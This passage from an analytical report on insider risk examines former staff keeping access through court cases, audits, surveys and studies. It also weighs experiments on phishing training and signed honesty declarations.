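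Closing his account faster might not have blocked his access. If Apple had disabled the account on time but the bug still let the laptop in, Apple's records would have shown a completed revocation and an auditor comparing dates would have passed it, even though the storage was still open. If OpenAI is right that Apple often fails to withdraw access at all, standard procedures would have been enough. A company can guard against both failures by testing a sample of closed accounts, from the kind of device a former employee might have kept, to confirm that they no longer open anything.

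Changing Liu's own accounts would not have blocked the alleged use of Peng's computer, because her credentials were valid. Apple could have caught that only by noticing unusual behaviour on a current employee's machine. It also could not have erased what Liu remembered, which his former colleagues were still relying on in March.

### OpenAI's accusation about its own leaver

On 14 October OpenAI told the court in the Apple lawsuit that a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. The employee had joined from Apple, stayed six months and returned to Apple in June. OpenAI's investigators came across the case while examining devices for the lawsuit.

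Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) lists what OpenAI says the files contained: detailed images, engineering and manufacturing data, supplier information, standards for cosmetic finishes, and reports on how to coat and seal components. The secrets in this case also concern hardware, not model weights. OpenAI also alleges that the employee later presented its product plans to senior Apple managers.

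The employee allegedly sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, their final day, when it was 9:00 on 1 June at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. An account set to close at 17:00 on the last day would have stayed open for about another 17 hours on Singapore time, or 32 on San Francisco time. To prevent these transfers, OpenAI would have had to withdraw access before the last day began in Singapore. The countersuit says the employee had also been sending documents in the preceding days.

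Apple says OpenAI raised the matter at 2 p.m. on Friday 9 October, and that Apple began investigating that afternoon and had found no confidential OpenAI information by Monday. Apple then asked for details that would help it search further, and OpenAI went to court instead of replying. Apple's lawyers also say the phone numbers OpenAI supplied did not match the employee's work number (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

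That last point is weak evidence for either side. OpenAI alleges that the files went to personal accounts, so one would expect a personal number, and a search of Apple's servers would miss documents that are still on a private phone. But OpenAI hasn't published the files' transfer records, and its description of them has changed. It referred to "more than a hundred" files in the October filing but "dozens" of documents by the time of the countersuit, as Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft* reports, though the two figures may count different things.

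The countersuit also alleges that Apple set a trap by mixing work files with private accounts, which lets it accuse almost anyone who leaves of theft. Shultz (2026), in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*, finds that premise believable but is unpersuaded by OpenAI's defence of Tan and Liu. That assessment seems right, because a company may run a sloppy or even self-serving offboarding process while a particular leaver also takes files on purpose. Apple insists that its case is about deliberate theft, not "inadvertent retention".

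If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company went about four months without noticing that a departing employee had sent out more than 100 files. Limits on outgoing traffic would hardly have slowed files this small. Software that flags company files going to private addresses might have caught the transfers, especially if the sender was known to be leaving.

### A year of copying at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on its supercomputing systems for AI. According to US prosecutors, he copied confidential files for about a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which made the transfers harder to detect. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese technology company, and then founded another.

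Google did not detect an upload until December 2023, after Ding had sent more files from China. The indictment alleges that he told a Google investigator he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and that he signed a statement saying he had deleted them. He resigned on 26 December, with 5 January 2024 as his intended last day. Within days, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors as the head of the Chinese start-up. It suspended his network access and locked his laptop before his intended last day.

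Google therefore revoked Ding's access before his employment ended, which is earlier than any standard requires, but he had copied the files many months before. Shorter-lived permissions would probably not have stopped him either, because he needed many of Google's systems for his job. Tighter limits on what each engineer could read might have reduced the amount he took.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and each theft count a maximum of ten. The thousands of pages he stole described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. They contained algorithmic insights and infrastructure know-how, but no model weights.

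The verdict established that Ding stole trade secrets. Details such as the signed deletion statement come from the prosecution's account, but they are consistent with his having decided to take material long before he told anyone he was leaving. xAI has accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying files a few days before he resigned. An employer that starts offboarding when it receives a resignation letter would also be too late to prevent copying in that situation.

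### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using the restricted model since the day of the announcement. One of them had access through work for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed the model's location from how Anthropic had named earlier models.

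Press accounts differ on whether this person still worked for the contractor or had already left, but the evidence for a current role is stronger. Bloomberg, which broke the story and had contact with the group, described the person as working at the contractor at the time. The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report attributes the use of Mythos Preview to contractors who misused an API key on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, apparently in the same incident. Neither account describes a key that Anthropic or a vendor forgot to cancel after someone left.

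This was misuse by people who still had a legitimate job, so faster offboarding would not have prevented it. Anthropic could have reduced the risk by restricting each key to the model it was issued for rating. Once it knew about the group, it could end the misuse completely by cancelling the key, which is impossible with stolen files.

The group told Bloomberg that it had wanted to try the model and had not used it for hacking. Outsiders can't confirm either claim. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread from a vendor's environment to its own systems.

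### Sabotage by an intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with AI model training. The intern worked on a research project in the company's advertising technology team. Unconfirmed posts online claimed that the intern had planted code in shared model files, and that the code ran when colleagues loaded the files and disrupted their training jobs.

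ByteDance rejected reports that put the damage at more than 8,000 processors and tens of millions of dollars. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It later sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The intern reportedly denied responsibility.

Even in ByteDance's version, all of this happened during the internship, so closing the account in August did not protect the earlier training runs. The company would still have had to find any shared files the intern had altered and rerun the experiments that depended on them. Sabotage may also take less time than theft, since a few altered lines can waste weeks of other people's work, and colleagues may spend much of that time looking for an accidental error.

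The size of the loss is unclear because the only detailed figures come from posts that ByteDance disputes. The company's statements include no estimate of the computing time it lost, and a damages claim is a legal demand that doesn't measure the actual loss.

### The Akhter brothers and the missed account

The clearest argument for revoking access very quickly comes from outside AI companies. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a contractor that hosted databases for US government agencies. Both had gone to prison years earlier for computer crimes, including one against the State Department. On 18 February 2025, the contractor fired both brothers in an online meeting shortly before 5 p.m.

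According to prosecutors, the brothers tried to get back into the company's network within minutes. The contractor had already cut off Sohaib's access but overlooked Muneeb's account. Muneeb allegedly used it to delete about 96 databases over roughly the next hour, beginning with one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. Many held records of freedom-of-information requests, and some held investigative files. Prosecutors also allege that a minute after deleting the first database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the logs.

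These are charges that prosecutors made public in December 2025. If they are accurate, closing both brothers' accounts before the meeting would have prevented the deletions, provided that neither had another way in. Waiting until the end of the working day would have been too late, as would waiting the full hour that US regulators have proposed for health records, or the 24 hours that power companies have to remove a dismissed worker's remote access.

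The same contractor could evidently remove access quickly, because it did so for one brother. The harm came from the other brother's account, which it missed, although its average delay for the two would have looked excellent.

An AI developer could face a similar incident if a dismissed infrastructure engineer could still delete checkpoints or stop a training run. Removing access quickly would matter even if large files were slow to copy, because deleting one takes seconds. Protected backups would limit the damage from any account the company failed to close.

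### When the misuse happened

| Timing | Case | Status of the claim | Would ending all access at the close of the last day have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before notice | Ding copied files at Google for about a year | Jury convicted him in January 2026 | No |
| During notice or on the last day | OpenAI employee sent files to personal accounts | OpenAI's allegation; Apple says it found no OpenAI files | No |
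| After departure | Liu downloaded Apple files | Apple's allegation; trial due in July 2027 | Partly, if Apple had also recovered the laptop or blocked it |
| After dismissal | Muneeb Akhter deleted government databases | Prosecutors' charges, made public in December 2025 | Only if the employer had acted before the dismissal meeting |
| During a current contract | Contractor gave a group a way into Mythos Preview | Press report; Anthropic also reported misuse by contractors | No |
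| During a current internship | Intern disrupted model training at ByteDance | ByteDance's allegation; intern reportedly denied it | No |

The exact date the OpenAI employee gave notice is not public, so some of those files may have gone out before the notice period. The Mythos Preview row is correct only if the contractor's role was current.

Better revocation could have helped in two of the six cases, but meeting a deadline would not have been enough. Apple would have had to recover a device or find an unknown bug, and the Akhters' employer would have had to check that both accounts were disabled before telling either brother he was fired. In the other four cases, the useful defences were limiting what each person could access and monitoring how they used it.

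### Why lawsuits are a biased sample

Six cases can show that a type of misuse is possible, but counting them says very little about which type is most common. An incident becomes public through the courts only after passing two filters:

*cases seen = incidents × chance that someone notices × chance that someone sues or prosecutes*

Suppose 100 people copy files before resigning and another 100 log in after they have left. Employers notice 10% of the copying, because it looks like normal work, and 50% of the logins, because they come from accounts that should be closed. If employers sue over a fifth of what they notice, two copying cases and ten login cases reach court. A reader of court records would conclude that logins after departure were five times as common as copying before it, although the two were equally common.

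The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because employers may check someone's past activity only after that person joins a competitor. Such checks would find plenty of copying before departure but miss a stranger using a contractor's old key. Ding's transfers went unnoticed for more than a year, and OpenAI discovered its own leaver's alleged transfers because another company sued it. Apple told the court that it could see only what was on company-issued devices, so it too expected to have missed a good deal.

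The decision to sue depends on money and strategy as well as harm. Apple is suing a rich company that is about to compete with it in hardware. A start-up that finds a former contractor's key still in use might cancel it and say nothing, because a lawsuit would reveal the mistake to customers and cost more than the damage. Trade-secret law also suits cases in which someone took valuable information, but fits poorly when someone ran a few queries on an unreleased model.

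Court cases may leave the facts unresolved. Apple settled its suit against the chip start-up Rivos in 2024, and the self-driving company Waymo settled its case against Uber in 2018, as JURIST notes, so no jury decided who had taken what in either case. Apple v. Liu could also end in a settlement before July 2027.

The largest gap in this evidence is the people who never appear in any record. Nobody has reason to sue a leaver who never uses a key that still works six months later, or an angry engineer who gives up after finding every account closed. Court cases therefore can't show how many leavers keep access, what fraction of them misuse it, or how much harm prompt revocation has prevented.

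## How often access outlasts a job: case collections, audits and surveys

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have collected hundreds of insider cases and looked for patterns in them. Auditors can compare personnel lists with open accounts to count some of the former staff who never appear in court records, and pollsters can ask former staff directly. The cases come largely from telecoms and technology companies, the audits from government offices, and the surveys from businesses in general. None of these sources gives a separate figure for AI developers.

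### Who committed sabotage, and how they got back in

The best-known collection belongs to CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) worked with the US Secret Service on *Insider Threat Study*, which examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider set out to damage an organisation or someone in it. They left out cases in which the main motive was theft or money. They found the incidents in news databases, court databases and Secret Service files, then used case papers and interviews to answer several hundred questions about each.

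At the time of the attack, 59% of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors. About half of them had been fired, 38% had resigned and 7% had been laid off. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of all cases.

In 43% of cases, the attacker had authorised access at the time of the attack. In 26%, the attacker had left the job and the employer had never disabled their access. In the other 31%, the attacker got in even though the employer had already disabled their access. The employer had therefore revoked access in some way in more than half of the cases where the attacker no longer had permission.

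Employers had often missed a means of access. One organisation disabled a dismissed system administrator's account immediately but overlooked his remote access through the firewall and did not change the password for the root account, which controls the whole machine. He put the system out of action for three days. A developer laid off in a downsizing used a former colleague's password three weeks later to deface the company's website. A month and a half after that, he returned and falsified 4,000 prices.

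Across all 49 cases, including those involving current staff, 33% of attackers used someone else's username and password, 20% used an account they had created without permission, and 15% used a shared group account. A deadline for closing a leaver's own account would not block any of these kinds of access.

Some saboteurs had also prepared their attacks in advance. A dismissed administrator at a defence manufacturer had planted a logic bomb, which is code that does damage when a set condition is met. Closing all his accounts on the day he left would not have removed it. The code deleted the only remaining copy of the company's production software, at an estimated cost of more than $10 million.

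### How long after leaving the attacks began

*Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis* (Flynn, Clark and colleagues, 2013) examines 46 sabotage cases from CERT's database, which by then held more than 800 cases of malicious insiders. Among the cases with detailed enough records, 63% involved access after termination, which the paper defines as the end of a person's employment. This is close to the earlier 59%, but both samples come from CERT's work and may overlap.

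Their charts also show when 28 of the attacks began:

| Start of the attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Before the day of termination | 5 |
| On the day | 8 |
| 1–14 days after | 3 |
| 15–49 days after | 5 |
| 50 days or more after | 7 |

Eight attacks came on the day of termination, more than on any other single day, and for those the difference between a one-hour and a 24-hour deadline could have mattered. But 12 of the 15 later attacks began more than two weeks after the person left, so a company that took a week to find and cancel every credential would still have finished before any of those 12 began. This is only weak evidence that thoroughness matters more than speed after the first day, because the numbers are small and the charts don't show which attackers used access that the employer had left open.

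Flynn and colleagues cite earlier CERT research in which over half of intellectual property thefts happened within 30 days of termination. That is a good reason to watch departing researchers closely but a weaker one to revoke access promptly, because Flynn and colleagues don't separate thefts before the last day from thefts after it, and revocation at departure can prevent only the later ones. Some of the clustering may also arise because a company that learns of a resignation will probably check recent downloads first. Linwei Ding did most of his copying at Google many months before he resigned.

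### Why case collections cannot give a rate of harm

CERT's collection has the same filters as any set of court cases. The Software Engineering Institute's 2017 slides, *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement*, cover US incidents with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, and exclude dismissed or settled cases. According to the institute's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), employers or investigators had detected all the incidents, most of which led to legal action.

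Even a complete list of attacks would not show how risky an open account is, because the risk also depends on how many leavers kept access. The 26% in the 2005 study represents about 13 attackers whose employers never disabled their access. If 1,000 leavers had kept access at comparable organisations over those years, the rate of sabotage would be 1.3%, but it would be only 0.0013% if a million had. Keeney and colleagues had no count of such leavers, and they warn against generalising from their cases.

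Without that count, it is also easy to misread the split between 31% and 26%. More attackers had lost their access than had kept it, which might suggest that disabling accounts is useless. But suppose employers had disabled access for 95% of leavers and left it open for 5%. The relative risk would then be

*(26 ÷ 5) ÷ (31 ÷ 95) ≈ 16*

Leavers with open access would have attacked 16 times as often as other leavers. The two groups would have attacked at the same rate only if employers had left access open for about 46% of leavers.

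Even a ratio of 16 would not prove that disabling accounts prevents attacks. A company that forgets accounts may also be careless about backups and shared passwords, which would make open accounts look more dangerous than they are. An employer may disable accounts fastest for the people it fears most, which would have the opposite effect.

### Comparing lists of leavers with live accounts

Auditors can count some of the accounts that stay open after people leave. They check the personnel department's list of leavers against a particular system and record how long each person's account stayed open.

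The Virginia Auditor of Public Accounts' *Department of Health Report on Audit*, for the year to June 2025, reports how often the department missed the state's 24-hour deadline for disabling a leaver's access. The department was late for 3% of leavers on its accounting system and 18% on its patient management system, and one account stayed open for 206 days. Managers blamed supervisors who were slow to tell HR that someone had left. That explains the delays, but it doesn't obviously explain why the late rate was six times higher on the patient management system.

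Texas did much better. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Statewide Desk Audit* (2026) covers 171 state agencies and universities. Over a year, 1,399 people with access to the state's financial systems or authority to approve payments left or transferred. Eleven of them, under 1%, kept system access for 2 to 39 days. The Comptroller's office runs a weekly report on departures across the agencies, which may help keep the number down.

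After a job ends, an out-of-date personnel record is far more common than a live login, as an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, illustrates. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that 1,821 (10%) of the 18,454 contractor staff whom the IRS listed as active in April 2023 no longer had a current contract. TIGTA found only 15 with live network access that October, although 12 of them could reach systems that held tax or personal data. It could not check another 299 because the IRS couldn't find their identification numbers.

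The highest rate among the US audits in this section comes from a mass departure. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, summarises a TIGTA report from August 2026 on staff who used their own devices for work. Of 52 who left between February and July 2025, 23 (44%) still had access on 1 October, when TIGTA alerted the IRS. The IRS removed access for all 23 the next day.

All 23 had joined a programme that paid staff to resign. The IRS workforce shrank by about a quarter that fiscal year, according to *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO also found that the IRS had failed to revoke network access on time for staff on paid leave, but the public version of the report gives no numbers. An AI company that lays off hundreds of people at once might have similar trouble even if its offboarding normally works well.

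FIPA's *Ex-employees kept network access in three govt departments* describes a Canadian audit that found an even higher rate, though in a small sample. In one department, 13 of the 25 accounts the auditor tested were still on the network when they should not have been.

| Audit | People or accounts checked | Access kept too long | Time kept | Any use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, central financial systems | 1,399 | 11 (0.8%) | 2–39 days | One login approved payments |
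| Virginia health department, accounting | 482 | 14 (3%) | 9–206 days | Not stated |
| Virginia health department, patient system | 211 | 38 (18%) | 3–61 days | Not stated |
| IRS former contractors still listed as active | 1,522, after leaving out 299 | 15 (1%) | At least five months | Not stated |
| IRS leavers using personal devices | 52 | 23 (44%) | At least two months | None, according to the IRS |
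| Canadian government department | 25 | 13 (52%) | Not stated | Five accounts |

These percentages can't be averaged into a general rate. The IRS figure covers only contractors the personnel system had already missed, while the Texas figure covers everyone with the relevant access who left or moved. If the 25 Canadian accounts were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Auditors may also choose systems where they expect problems.

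Some audit findings concern missing paperwork. In Virginia, HR could not confirm that 9 of 25 sampled leavers (36%) had lost their access within 24 hours. The Illinois Auditor General reported that a state department could not produce badge-removal forms for 7 of 46 leavers (15%). Some of those people may have lost access on time, and a completed form would not prove that a badge had stopped working.

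Auditors can also miss access that doesn't appear under the leaver's name. In a 2025 review of a state payroll system, the Florida Department of Financial Services found one former employee who had kept access for nearly six weeks, and six user IDs it could not validate against staff records. A service account key, like the one in the example of the engineer who left on a Friday, would be even harder to find this way. The share of all credentials that outlast the job is therefore probably higher than the share of accounts closed late.

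### Late accounts and misused ones

A late account gives someone an opportunity. It causes harm only if somebody uses it, and the use does damage:

*expected harm = late accounts × chance of use × chance that the use does damage × size of the damage*

Auditors are good at measuring how often access outlasts a job, but they only occasionally measure how often leavers use it. The IRS gave TIGTA evidence that none of the 23 leavers with access through personal devices had connected to the IRS network after leaving. That is reassuring, but even if 12% of such leavers used their access, a group of 23 would include no cases about one time in twenty.

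Five of the 13 open accounts in the Canadian department were used after their holders had left. Managers checked and said the users had mainly looked at their own employment data. They had no right to log in, but this is very different from stealing research. The auditor also found 48 former employees with working logins to 11 of the department's applications, but only one case of unauthorised access.

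People who still work for an organisation can also keep access after losing permission to use a system. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) concerns a data platform with records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers. Some users logged in after the IRS had withdrawn their permission, because nobody had set up the request system to notify the platform's administrators. TIGTA redacted the number of these users, but found no sign in the access logs that they had viewed taxpayer records without authority.

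In the most worrying case, from the Texas audit, somebody used a university employee's login to approve 32 payments worth $835,412 the day after the employee's termination. The auditors could not tell whether it was the former employee or a colleague with the password. They classed the payments as unapproved but did not say that any were fraudulent, and a colleague may have been clearing a backlog. The audit is also inconsistent about this employee. It states that none of the 11 people whose access was removed late approved a payment after leaving, but its results list a late removal and the unauthorised approval at the same university.

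How often leftover access is used in government offices may be a poor guide to how often it would be used at AI companies. Few people have a reason to go back into a state accounting system, but an unreleased model could attract competitors, foreign governments and curious people. The possible damage is also greater. Because a developer can't recover copied weights, even a very low chance that someone uses leftover access could justify considerable effort to remove it.

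### Surveys of former staff

Surveys produce much higher figures than most audits. According to the World Economic Forum's *The data security threat from former employees* (2014), 89% of people in one survey kept access to at least one application from an old job, and 49% had logged in after leaving. The 89% includes anyone who kept even one login, whether to email, PayPal or "other sensitive corporate applications". The figure is also twelve years old, and fewer companies then ran everything through a central login.

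In a newer survey by PasswordManager.com, 40% of 1,200 US workers said they had used a former employer's password after leaving, and 15% were still doing so, according to the site's own account, *4 in 10 Workers Hack Former Employer Passwords for Personal Use*. The site covers password tools and benefits from concern about badly managed passwords. CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey Suggests 4 in 10 Workers Use Former Work Passwords* (2025) reports that the survey was run through the online polling service Pollfish.

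Most people who logged in to a former employer's accounts wanted to save money, which suggests they were after paid subscriptions more than company secrets. Sixty per cent said they could log in because nobody had changed the password. Closing their personal accounts on time would not have ended that access. Some employers also rely on former staff to remember passwords, as 17% of workers said a former employer had contacted them because it had forgotten one.

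An earlier PasswordManager.com survey found a rate of 47%, according to Dark Reading's *Almost Half of Former Employees Say Their Passwords Still Work*. The survey covered 1,000 workers who had held company passwords in previous jobs. The 2025 sample seems to have been broader, so the drop from 47% to 40% is not good evidence that employers have improved.

### Surveys of employers

Employers' own accounts are more favorable. HRTech Edge's *Most Enterprises Think Identity Access Is Secure, New Research Suggests Otherwise* describes a survey of 500 IT and security decision-makers by HID, which sells identity products, and the FIDO Alliance, which promotes login standards. Nearly 95% said they could revoke all of a leaver's physical and digital access within 24 hours. Yet 35% had experienced delays or failures in the past two years, according to ASIS International's *Complex, Siloed Physical–Digital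 Identity Management Creates Fragile Security Posture*.

These answers are compatible, because the first concerns what a company can do and the second whether it ever failed to do so. The 35% is also a share of companies, so it is a poor guide to the share of leavers. Suppose a company has 100 departures in two years and revocations fail independently of one another. A failure rate of 0.4% would give it about a 35% chance of at least one failure. At the 3% rate on Virginia's accounting system, the chance would be about 95%.

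Many of the companies in the survey have probably had offboarding failures they don't know about, since IT staff are unlikely to tell a pollster about an account they have forgotten. The other explanation, which seems less likely, is that these companies are much better at offboarding than Virginia's health department.

### Keys and AI agents

There is less evidence on API keys, and most of it comes from companies that sell a fix for the problem. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 818 IT and security professionals in June 2024, commissioned by the security vendor Astrix, found that only 20% of their organisations had formal processes for offboarding and revoking API keys. This figure doesn't measure how often keys stay active after someone leaves. A small company may cancel a leaver's keys by hand without a formal process, and a company that has a process may still miss many of them.

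NHIMG cites a more relevant figure from Entro Security, another vendor, which claims that 91% of former employees' tokens remain active after offboarding. The figure counts tokens rather than people, so a few engineers who each created hundreds could account for most of the total. The problem is real, but the figure is weak evidence of how many former employees keep their access.

Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks via NHI* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis Security, which sells identity tools, commissioned the survey. Because the question covers both creating and removing identities, the result doesn't show how many organisations have a rule for AI agents whose owner leaves, or how many such agents keep running.

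In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 92% of firms did not replace machine credentials every 90 days, and about three-quarters were deploying AI agents that need privileged credentials, according to SC Media's *Survey*. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 76% in the same survey had seen growth in service accounts, keys and other non-human identities.

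This evidence is about routine key replacement, which can matter a great deal after someone leaves. If a firm replaces every key each quarter, a forgotten key stops working within about 90 days, even if nobody tells the IT team that its creator has left.

### Fast and slow employers

None of these audits, surveys and case studies compares harm at employers that close accounts quickly with harm at similar employers that take longer. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether prompt revocation reduces harm.

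Flynn and colleagues came closest, by checking whether their 46 cases fitted four proposed defences, including a thorough procedure for ending a leaver's access. They called the results supportive but inconclusive because they lacked enough cases and baseline data, and they knew of no organisation that had tried the defences in the form they described. A case fits a defence if the defence might have helped, but the fit doesn't show whether the attacker would have found another way in, as 31% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study did after their employers had disabled their access.

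The Texas data are partly suited to testing whether agencies that remove access faster are safer, because they cover 171 organisations that use the same financial systems under the same rules. But they include only one questionable login among 1,399 leavers and transfers in a year. Even if the faster agencies were safer, it could take many years of records to show it, and a single AI developer has far fewer departures to study.

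## Experiments on security training and signed policies

Researchers have run experiments on training and signing because an employer can justify training only half its staff far more easily than letting half of all departing staff keep working accounts. Most of the training experiments use phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get a password or install malicious software. Most of the signing experiments test whether people lie for small sums of money. All the experiments described here took place outside AI companies.

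### Annual courses

UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre, requires its full-time staff to take an online security course every year. The course has videos and quizzes and deals heavily with phishing. In 2023 the centre sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds and recorded who clicked the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compared the clicks with the date each person had last completed the course.

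People who had just taken the course did no better than people who had taken it long before. For every additional 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). If the course gave protection that wore off, the factor would be above 1.

This part of the study was not a randomised trial. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no group that had never taken it, and the result would have been just as flat if everyone had permanently remembered what the course taught. But earlier research makes that unlikely. According to Ho and colleagues' review, security quiz scores rise straight after a course and return to their old level within four to five months, or within one month in a study by Zhang and colleagues. If quiz knowledge affected clicking much, staff should have clicked less in the first month after the course,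 and they didn't. For phishing, it probably matters little whether a rule requires a course every 12 months, as the payment card standard does, or every 15, as the power grid standard does.

Other studies of awareness courses have produced conflicting and inconclusive results. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 employees at a US university, in which people who had completed the training clicked more often than those who hadn't, although the groups were not truly random. They also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. Organisations that invest in training probably also invest in better software, so the training may not be the cause.

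### Feedback after a mistake

In embedded training, a person who clicks on a simulated phishing link immediately sees a page that explains the mistake. The idea is that people learn best just after an error. UC San Diego Health tested this in a randomised trial that divided its staff into five groups of up to about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to the email they had fallen for.

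The training helped slightly, reducing the odds of clicking by 9.5%, which Ho and colleagues translate into a difference of 1.7 percentage points. A simple average of their figures for the ten emails gives a click rate of about 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups.

The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

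Suppose an attacker sends such emails to 20 people who can reach an AI developer's model weights, and each person clicks independently at the hospital's average rate. The chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. If the developer limits access to five people, the chance falls to about 52% without training. An attacker would not get the weights from a click alone, particularly at a company with extra login checks like Anthropic's.

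In an earlier and longer trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,773 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT services for 15 months. Staff who failed a test saw a training page with advice, a video and optional exercises. The training made them more likely to fall for later emails than staff in the control group. One explanation Lain and colleagues suggest is that the page gave people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

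Other measures in the same trial worked better. Simple warnings at the top of suspicious emails reduced dangerous clicks, and more detailed warnings did not do significantly better. Employees also used a reporting button to identify hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before. Staff evidently helped detect phishing even though the training had not made them less likely to fall for it.

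*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024), a follow-up with fewer participants, helps to explain the small benefit at the hospital. It concludes that embedded training works mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat, and that employees rarely read the content because they lack time or don't expect it to help. Ho and colleagues note that people who received the training in that experiment did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. This slightly strengthens the case for the posters that power companies may use as quarterly reminders, although the experiment did not test posters.

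### Why companies overestimate their training

Many companies judge their training by its own statistics, without a control group. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on measuring the effect of phishing campaigns, warns that employees often get training because they have just done something risky, so the trained and untrained groups differ from the start.

A hypothetical company shows how large the error can be. It has 100 careless employees, who click on 30% of phishing emails, and 900 careful ones, who click on 5%. On the first email, 30 careless and 45 careful employees click and receive training that has no effect. On the second, about 15% of the trained group click, compared with 7% of everyone else, so the training appears to have doubled the risk. A manager who looks only at the trained group instead sees clicks fall from 75 to about 11, an apparent improvement of 85%.

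Laboratory studies avoid this problem, but their participants are volunteers who have set time aside. In one study they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas at UC San Diego Health more than three-quarters of training sessions lasted less than a minute. Ho and colleagues think this is one reason why early laboratory results were so much better than results from real workplaces.

### Acknowledging a page without reading it

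Each training page at the hospital ended with a button for acknowledging that the person had completed it, much like the button on a company's security policy. Staff clicked it in 24% of sessions. Over half of all sessions ended within ten seconds, and in 37% to 51%, depending on the type of page, the recorded time was zero. (Browsers that block the timing software may account for some of the zeros.)

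The figures also show that an acknowledgment is poor evidence that someone read the page. On the general text page, staff clicked the button in 32.6% of sessions, but only a quarter of sessions lasted longer than 19 seconds. So staff must have acknowledged the page within 19 seconds in at least 7.6% of sessions. That is at least 23% of the acknowledgments, and the true share could be much higher.

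These employees could close the page without penalty. If an employer requires staff to acknowledge a policy before getting access, nearly everyone will click, including most of the people who would otherwise have left the page at once. The high completion rate will be even weaker evidence of who has read the policy.

Interactive pages may work better. Staff had to answer every question to reach the button, and those who had done so at least once had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than colleagues who had received the interactive training but not finished it. People who finish an exercise may already be more careful. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who finished the text pages showed no such advantage. Their argument is partly persuasive, but answering a series of questions takes more patience than scrolling to a button, so the two types of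 page may have selected different kinds of people.

### The signature at the top of the form

The best-known experiments on signing concern where the signature goes. In 2012 Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. They argued that signing first brings ethics to mind before people have a chance to cheat.

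The paper included two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. In the first experiment, participants received money for each puzzle they reported solving. 79% of those who signed at the bottom of the form exaggerated, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Governments spent time and money applying the finding to their own forms.

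*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants in total. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2012 experiments. The last study directly replicated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original number. Signing first made no significant difference in any of the six studies.

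Psychologists often express such results as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

*d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation*

In the 2012 laboratory experiments, signing first had effect sizes (*d*) of −1.05 and −0.53 on reported performance, where a negative number means less cheating. In the six new studies, the effect sizes ranged from −0.05 to 0.11.

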